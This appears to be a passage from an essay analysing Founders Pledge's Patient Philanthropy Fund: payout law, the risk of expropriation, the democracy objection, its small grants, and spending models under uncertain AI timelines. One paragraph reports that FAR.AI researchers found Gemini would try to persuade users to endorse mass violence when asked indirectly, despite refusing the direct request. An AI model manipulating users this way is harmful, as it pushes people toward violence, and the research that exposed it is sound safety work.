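A foundation that earned 7% and paid out 5% would grow about sevenfold in a century. If it earned the 5.2% that *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* forecasts for global shares, it would barely grow. A foundation that gives nothing risks losing its tax exemption as well as owing these taxes. In *Determination Letter 1021029* (2010), the IRS revoked the exemption of a private foundation that made no grants and whose only recorded activity was trading stocks.

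But Americans can avoid the payout requirement by using a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* criticises these accounts because they have no annual payout requirement and the charities that hold them earn fees on money that stays invested. Most donors do not wait decades to give the money away. Bridgespan (2024) cites a national study that found a median payout rate of 9%, well above the foundations' minimum. A patient donor could still legally leave an account invested for many years.

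Thorstad's reported claim is therefore closest to the truth for an American private foundation that wants to pay out almost nothing. Bouchard's own reply to Trammell also seems to conflict with the claim, because Bouchard describes a ban "even in countries like England" as still to come.

Payout requirements may also achieve less than their supporters hope. In Trammell's model of patient and impatient funders, if the law forces the patient funder to spend early, the impatient one can spend less now and save more for later, which offsets part of the extra spending. The case for a payout requirement is stronger where no impatient funder is paying for the work.

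### Whether a fund can keep its assets for centuries

Laws can also change after donors have committed their money. Max Daniel, who sits on the Management Committee, asked in the forum post *US bill limiting patient philanthropy?* whether a US Senate bill that aimed to get charitable money to those in need faster would restrict funds of this kind. As of August 2026, the payout requirement for foundations had not changed, according to Fortune's *Philanthropy's best kept secret* (2026). Bouchard guesses that governments would almost certainly outlaw patient philanthropy if such funds began to grow as their supporters project.

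Critics of very long-lived funds point out that the Greco-Roman world was full of endowed temples and hospitals, none of which is known to survive. Few waqfs (Islamic charitable endowments) lasted or grew. The Catholic Church owned perhaps a quarter of England before the Crown took its property. A fund can also shrink without anyone seizing it. The estate of Wellington Burt, a rich American, lost about three-quarters of its value after inflation during almost a century of strong economic growth.

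Trammell made three replies in his 2020 paper on discounting, and the critics have answered each of them:

- Some founders may not have intended their endowments to be permanent. Critics respond that founders of temples and monasteries usually did, that Islamic law required it of waqfs, and that most endowments did not close on a planned date.
- One conquest can destroy many endowments at once, so the number of failures exaggerates the risk. If such conquests strike at random with a rate of 0.5% a year, a waqf has a 0.7% chance of lasting a thousand years. Splitting it into a billion tiny waqfs would not change that, but an observer who saw them all disappear might put the chance below one in a billion. Critics respond that real waqfs had separate managers and assets, so their failures still count as evidence.
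- The record would tell more heavily against large long-term funds if the risk rose with a fund's size, and Trammell doubts that it does. Critics think it plainly does, because great fortunes attract people with the power to take them.

Trammell is right in his second reply that a thousand endowments lost in one invasion count as one data point. This makes the historical risk harder to measure, but it does not show that the risk was low. He also thought there had been too few modern attempts at long-term trusts to draw any conclusion, and he counted Franklin's as a partial success.

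The yearly rate of loss matters more than whether a fund can last forever. At 0.5% a year, a fund has a 61% chance of surviving a century, and the risk only slightly reduces a 7% return. Critics cite an estimate that 99% of organisations die within a century, which works out at about 4.6% a year and would cancel most of the return. If benefits rise logarithmically with spending, a fund facing that risk should spend at least 4.6% of its assets every year, close to what American law requires of foundations. The estimate includes businesses, which fail for many reasons that would not affect a charity with no customers or debts, so the true rate for a well-run fund is probably lower, though nobody knows by how much.

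If a government seized companies in one country, the Fund would lose only part of its portfolio. However, its legal ownership is all in one place, so a change in English law could affect everything. Founders Pledge could make a total loss less likely by dividing the money between funds in several countries, but as *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* points out, expropriation and value drift would still lower the expected return. Another defence, included in the 2020 proposal, was to spend the money if the risk of expropriation rose sharply. That would work only if the committee saw the danger coming and found good uses for the money in time.

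### The objection from democracy

Some critics think governments would be right to stop these funds from growing. Bouchard argues that legal limits on patient philanthropy prevent foundations from accumulating wealth and power indefinitely. He cites the economist Thomas Piketty, who has warned that inequality grows when returns on capital stay above economic growth, though Piketty has not written about patient philanthropy directly. Patient philanthropy generally relies on that same gap. Bouchard thinks that if governments allowed the practice, it would almost certainly contribute eventually to outcomes such as oligarchy or authoritarian rule.

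According to UK Fundraising, the philosopher Theodore Lechterman examines perpetual giving, among other practices, in a book. He starts from the idea that citizens of a democracy should settle their common affairs on equal terms, which is hard when private wealth dictates social outcomes. A perpetual fund prolongs the problem, since the preferences of a few rich people can influence public life long after they have died.

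The strength of this objection depends on the fund's starting size. By the end of Trammell's 279-year example, the fund is about 660 times larger relative to ordinary investors' wealth. The Patient Philanthropy Fund's $3.2 million would then carry about as much weight as $2.1 billion does today, which is less than several living philanthropists have. A $10 billion foundation that did the same would carry as much weight as $6.6 trillion does today, and a handful of trustees would control it.

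Supporters can reply that democracies neglect future people, who cannot vote, and that a fund acting for them helps correct this. But future people cannot appoint or dismiss the trustees either, so the fund would be no more accountable to them than a government is. As a partial compromise, English law lets a charitable trust ask the Charity Commission or a court to allow it to accumulate income beyond the usual limit, which gives a public body some say over how long private donors can keep their money growing.

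## When the Fund may spend, and whether AI is the occasion

Under Founders Pledge's rules, the Management Committee may give away less than 1% of the Fund each year, to the best opportunity it can find at the time. It makes a large grant only when "an extraordinary time, need, or opportunity arises".

Founders Pledge does not define "extraordinary" in its launch statement or on the Fund's web page. *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund* mentioned a grant-making policy, but the web page has only a short description of the strategy. Two examples suggest what Founders Pledge has in mind. At the launch, it praised the early donors to the Pugwash Conferences, Cold War meetings of scientists that contributed to nuclear arms control agreements. In *How the Patient Philanthropy and Global Catastrophic Risks Funds work together*, it gives the example of a pandemic. Its faster-moving fund would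 act if the pandemic could cause a global catastrophe, and the Patient Philanthropy Fund would act too if the pandemic might threaten humanity's existence.

The donors to Pugwash paid for conversations years before these led to treaties, whereas the pandemic grant would come after the emergency had begun. AI may already qualify if the committee is willing to spend as early as the Pugwash donors did, but if it follows the pandemic example, it might wait until something has gone badly wrong.

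Nobody in 2021 could have listed every event that would justify a large grant, so some vagueness was sensible. But without a public test, donors cannot tell whether the committee has waited too long. The balance usually grows in the meantime, so the Fund can appear to be succeeding even if the committee should already have spent the money.

### The four small grants

The yearly grants are meant to give the committee practice and a track record. Founders Pledge intends them to be 0.1% to 1% of the Fund.

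| Year | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Peace and Security Funders Group | $2,000 | An analysis of nuclear security by its director, Alex Toma, after the MacArthur Foundation stopped funding the field |
| 2023 | Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund | $2,000 | Work to reduce catastrophic risks, including those from AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons |
| 2024 | Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $2,600 | UK policy on extreme risks from AI and biotechnology |
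| 2025 | METR | $5,393 | Tests of how well AI systems act on their own, and research on how long a task they can complete |

The four grants total $11,993, or less than 0.4% of what the Fund now holds. The 2024 grant was about 0.1% of the Fund and the 2025 grant about 0.2%, so the committee has stayed near the bottom of its range. At the current balance, the committee could give up to about $32,000 a year. As of November 2026, Founders Pledge had not listed a grant for that year, although the previous three all date from August or September.

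Grants this small show that the committee can choose a recipient and send money. They are poor preparation for committing several million dollars within weeks, when a mistake would cost far more. But the METR grant is directly relevant to the Fund's main decision, because better measurements of AI progress would help the committee judge when to spend.

### A second fund that spends now

In 2022 Founders Pledge launched the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, which also aims to reduce large threats to humanity but makes grants continually. According to Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report*, the fund received $8.25 million in 2025, granted $1.68 million to ten projects and had $7.46 million available that December. That balance was more than twice the Patient Philanthropy Fund's, even though the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund is designed to spend quickly.

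Founders Pledge illustrated the choice between the funds with two imaginary startup founders who worry about AI. Alex thinks transformative AI may arrive soon and will come from current machine learning methods with more computing power. Alex is also fairly optimistic about current safety research, and gives 20% to the patient fund and 80% to the other fund. Bo expects powerful AI to work quite differently, which would leave today's safety research with little value. Bo also thinks progress could take people by surprise, leaving very little time for safety work that might need enormous resources. Bo gives 80% to the patient fund and 20% to the other, mainly to help avoid a war between the United States and China.

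Alex's technical forecast has held up better so far. The strongest AI systems of 2026 are still machine learning models, trained with much more computing power than earlier ones. Bo's worry about surprise remains reasonable, but preparing for surprise requires a large reserve that can be spent quickly, and the Fund holds only $3.2 million.

The two funds also suit different views about how long the danger will last. Some researchers believe humanity is passing through a "time of perils", when it can destroy itself but has not yet developed good defences. Founders Pledge suggests the spending fund for donors who think this period is now and will be short, and the patient fund for those who expect the worst danger later. Donors who expect many such periods might split their money between the two funds.

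In November 2024 Founders Pledge acknowledged that experts had begun to expect advanced AI sooner, and that some donors were reconsidering patient philanthropy as a result. It advised donors who saw AI as more urgent to hedge by giving both to the Fund and to more immediate work. That is reasonable advice for someone torn between two worldviews. But Founders Pledge accepts that splitting a donation means giving up some expected impact, since a donor who thought one fund even 2% better would give it everything if they considered only expected value.

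By 2026, other staff at Founders Pledge were writing with more urgency. *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) calls the risks of the most advanced AI "no longer hypothetical" and reports more than $1 million for five projects, including $200,000 directly from the Founders Pledge community. One recipient, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, got $100,000 to build public support for Britain's AI safety institutions. The patient fund had given it $2,600 two years earlier.

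### Whether this is an unusually influential time

The philosopher Will MacAskill used to argue against the idea that the present is the most important moment in history. He explained his reasoning in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. A person could have been born at any time, so living at the most important one would be a remarkable coincidence. Technological progress had also been steady for a century, which gave little reason to expect its pace to change suddenly.

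The coincidence argument sets a low starting probability, but specific evidence can raise it a great deal. MacAskill now works at Forethought on how to prepare for an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI speeds up its own development and compresses decades of progress into a few years. In its 2026 post, Founders Pledge gives some evidence of how far AI has come, reporting that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos can break into computer networks without human help, faster and more reliably than most specialists.

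If the important period is close, there are good reasons to spend before it arrives. A commenter on *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 forum post, argued that work aimed at an early arrival of powerful AI has more leverage because fewer people are doing it, the risk is higher and less will have changed by the time it matters. Some opportunities also have deadlines that a donor who waits until 2030 would miss. The Global Catastrophic Risks Fund paid FAR.AI and Apart Research to build tests of whether AI models manipulate people, because the EU's AI Office was due to gain enforcement powers in August 2026 and lacked the capacity to build them itself.

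Bo objected that early work may turn out not to help. FAR.AI's record is evidence against this, at least for current models. Its researchers found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though it refused the same request when they made it directly. After they reported this, Google cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. It is much harder to tell whether such work will make future, more capable systems safer, and Bo could fairly say that this is what matters.

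### What AI could do for a patient investor

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (December 2025), gives patient investors a new reason for hope. It argues that extra capital has tended to earn less and less because it needs workers to use it. A worker who already has two hammers, for example, gets little use from a third. If robots can do the work, the paper argues, capital stays productive as it accumulates, and eventually nearly all income goes to its owners.

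Trammell expects interest rates in such an economy to be many times higher than 5%. Foundations and charitable trusts, especially those committed to spending slowly, would then own a growing share of the world's wealth. At 30% a year, for example, the Fund's current balance would pass $100 million in about 13 years rather than about 50.

But the essay is not a forecast of when this will happen, and several of its details are discouraging for a small fund:

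- Much of the growth may go to private companies, which only large investors can easily buy into. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. The Fund does not plan to widen its investments until it reaches $10 million.
- Share prices may fall even as dividends rise, which would hurt a fund that had to sell shares in an emergency.
- Trammell suggests that governments may need to tax capital heavily, or make people spend a minimum share of their wealth, to limit inequality. Either could stop the Fund from growing.

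A reader of the essay objected that AI systems will probably end up owning most capital, leaving humans with almost none. If so, shares bought in 2026 may be worth very little to any charity. Trammell returned to the subject in a March 2026 Forethought interview, *Will automation cause runaway inequality?*, where he discussed how to measure whether capital is starting to reproduce itself without labour. The committee could use a measure like that as one of its tests for an extraordinary time.

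Even very high returns would not by themselves justify a lone funder saving more, because with logarithmic benefits they do not change the share it should spend each year. To save more, the funder would need to believe that the later period matters more, or that benefits diminish more slowly than the logarithmic case assumes.

MacAskill thinks the later period does matter more. In *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a July 2026 Forethought podcast, he and his colleague Tom Davidson argued that large donors should spend most of their money during the intelligence explosion rather than before it. They thought investments could plausibly grow 10 to 100 times first. Charities could then hire thousands of AI researchers without today's difficulty in finding staff, and donors who adapted quickly could find bargains that large institutions were too slow to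 notice. They also discussed reasons for doubt. New donors might crowd out the old ones, and good philanthropy might depend on real-world lessons that no amount of AI labour can speed up. They considered the case for waiting much weaker for small donors, and the Patient Philanthropy Fund is small by the standards of this debate.

In August, Manifund, a charity that funds projects through an online platform, published *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. MacAskill had estimated in a draft that a large donor might give away 5% of its money before the end of 2029. Manifund thought the figure should be 30% to 50%. It argued mainly that other donors already own shares in AI companies, so their money will multiply too. Suppose a donor could provide half of all funding by giving $1 billion this year. If it waited until everyone's investments had grown tenfold, it could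 give $10 billion, but if others were then giving $1 trillion, its share would be only about 1% of the total.

On those numbers, waiting does more good only if a given share of the funding matters at least 50 times as much later. Manifund picked the numbers to make a point, but the Fund is worse placed in one respect, because its broad index of shares would probably grow more slowly than the fortunes of AI founders and staff. Manifund also argued that organisations need years to find out what works, and that donors need practice before they can give large sums well. MacAskill partly agrees, saying that the best use of money now may be "investment-like giving", which allows more and better giving later.

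If the committee keeps making grants at its 2025 rate, the Fund will give away less than 1% of its money between now and the end of 2029, well below even MacAskill's figure.

### How much to spend when the date is uncertain

A donor who does not know when AI will transform the world can still work out a spending plan. Dickens (2026), in *Donation timing under uncertainty about AI timelines*, starts by assuming that money will stop mattering after that transformation, "the singularity". Dickens would give 20% of the starting sum each year if the singularity were certain to happen in five years, and 10% if it were certain to happen in ten. A donor who thinks the two dates equally likely can put half the money into each plan, which means giving 15% a year for five years (half of 20% plus half of 10%) and then 5% a year for another five.

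Dickens then replaced the two dates with a full range of possible dates centred on seven years from now. The best plan in this model is to give about 20% in the first year and less in each later year. For the Fund, that would mean a first-year budget of about $650,000.

Forecasts of slower AI progress lead to a much smaller budget, though it still exceeds the Fund's limit. Trammell's essay cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined answers gave a 25% chance of machines that could do all human work by 2058 and a 50% chance by just after 2100. The survey predates most of the progress that has made donors reconsider. If we fit a lognormal curve to those two dates and apply Dickens's method, the Fund should give away about 3% in the first year, or nearly $100,000.

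Trammell's rule for a lone funder with logarithmic benefits also implies faster spending. A median wait of seven years implies about a 10% chance each year that money stops mattering. Adding this to the discount rate means spending at least 10% of the fund a year. Under that rule, a 1% limit makes sense only if all the risks, including the arrival of transformative AI, total less than 1% a year.

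This conclusion is weaker when other funders support the same cause. In the earlier example of two funders with equal budgets, the patient one waited about 80 years. If both face an extra 10% yearly chance that money becomes useless, the wait falls to about six years. But a $3.2 million fund that shares a cause with a $10 billion one would still wait nearly 70 years, by which time its money would almost certainly have become useless. This strange result depends on the large funder eventually cutting its spending to almost nothing, which is hard to believe when so much new AI money is on its way.

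Dickens's starting assumption is also open to dispute. MacAskill and Davidson do not treat the arrival of human-level AI as a deadline, because they expect money to be especially useful just afterwards. Dickens's model also leaves out investment returns. One commenter thought that hedge funds specialising in AI might keep earning 50% to 100% a year, which would favour saving. Someone replied that funds with a few outstanding years usually fall back to average, and that the market has probably already priced in whatever made them successful. The Fund invests in an index fund, so it could not count on such returns in any case.

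### Whether the world lacks a reserve

A few weeks after the launch, Rojc (2021) argued in *A New Fund Wants to Embrace “Patient Philanthropy”* that the Fund was superfluous. Foundations, donor-advised funds and rich families already have trillions of dollars invested, and Rojc thought that in a crisis they would lack the will to spend the money. He added that even $100 million left to grow for decades would be less than the richest people could give on a whim. He suggested that the Fund choose one threat in advance and build expertise in it, so that its managers would know when to step in.

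Trammell had already told Vox that the Fund would do the most good if need rose very sharply or if funding fell. The trustees of a reserve dedicated to such moments could spend while other donors were still deciding, without having to abandon other commitments.

Two large falls in funding have already occurred. When the MacArthur Foundation stopped funding nuclear security work, the Fund paid $2,000 for a study of the consequences. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 removed a major new source of money for the Fund's own field, work on humanity's long-term future. Two years later, Founders Pledge reported that no need or opportunity had yet warranted a large grant. The Fund was too small to replace either donor, but both losses were the type Trammell had described, and the committee evidently did not consider them extraordinary.

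The cuts to American foreign aid in early 2025 are a less direct test, since global health is outside the Fund's main purpose. Founders Pledge responded by raising money for a new Rapid Response Fund. Its *Improving global health and development* reports that this fund distributed more than $13 million in six months, about four times what the Patient Philanthropy Fund had saved in five years. This supports Rojc's view that the money already exists, but also suggests that he underestimated donors' willingness to give it. Some foundations also spent more of their endowments that year. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Philanthropy Opens the Vault* reports that MacArthur raised its yearly payout from 5% to 6.5% in response to the Trump administration's actions, which still leaves more than nine-tenths of the money invested.

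New AI fortunes have made Rojc's point about size much stronger. Asterisk estimates that the OpenAI Foundation and donors connected with Anthropic may have about $400 billion for charity. *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026), from the development think tank CGD, projects that the AI boom will bring in $50 billion to $100 billion a year in donations within a few years. If the Patient Philanthropy Fund grew 7% a year without new donations, it would hold about $4 million in 2030 and $16 million in 2050. At the lower end of CGD's range, AI donors would give away $4 million about every 45 minutes.

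Most of that windfall will go to causes other than AI safety, and it may arrive slowly. *We need unhobbled donors*, a forum post from May 2026, argues that small donors should therefore give early, to neglected projects that the largest funders will not start themselves. The Fund could do this now with a few hundred thousand dollars if the committee treated the years before the windfall as an extraordinary opportunity.

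The windfall also depends heavily on the value of two companies. If their shares collapsed, many charities could lose their main donors at once, while a reserve invested across global stock markets would probably hold its value better than those shares. That is a good argument for keeping some charitable money outside AI companies, although a reserve of $3.2 million could rescue only a few small organisations.
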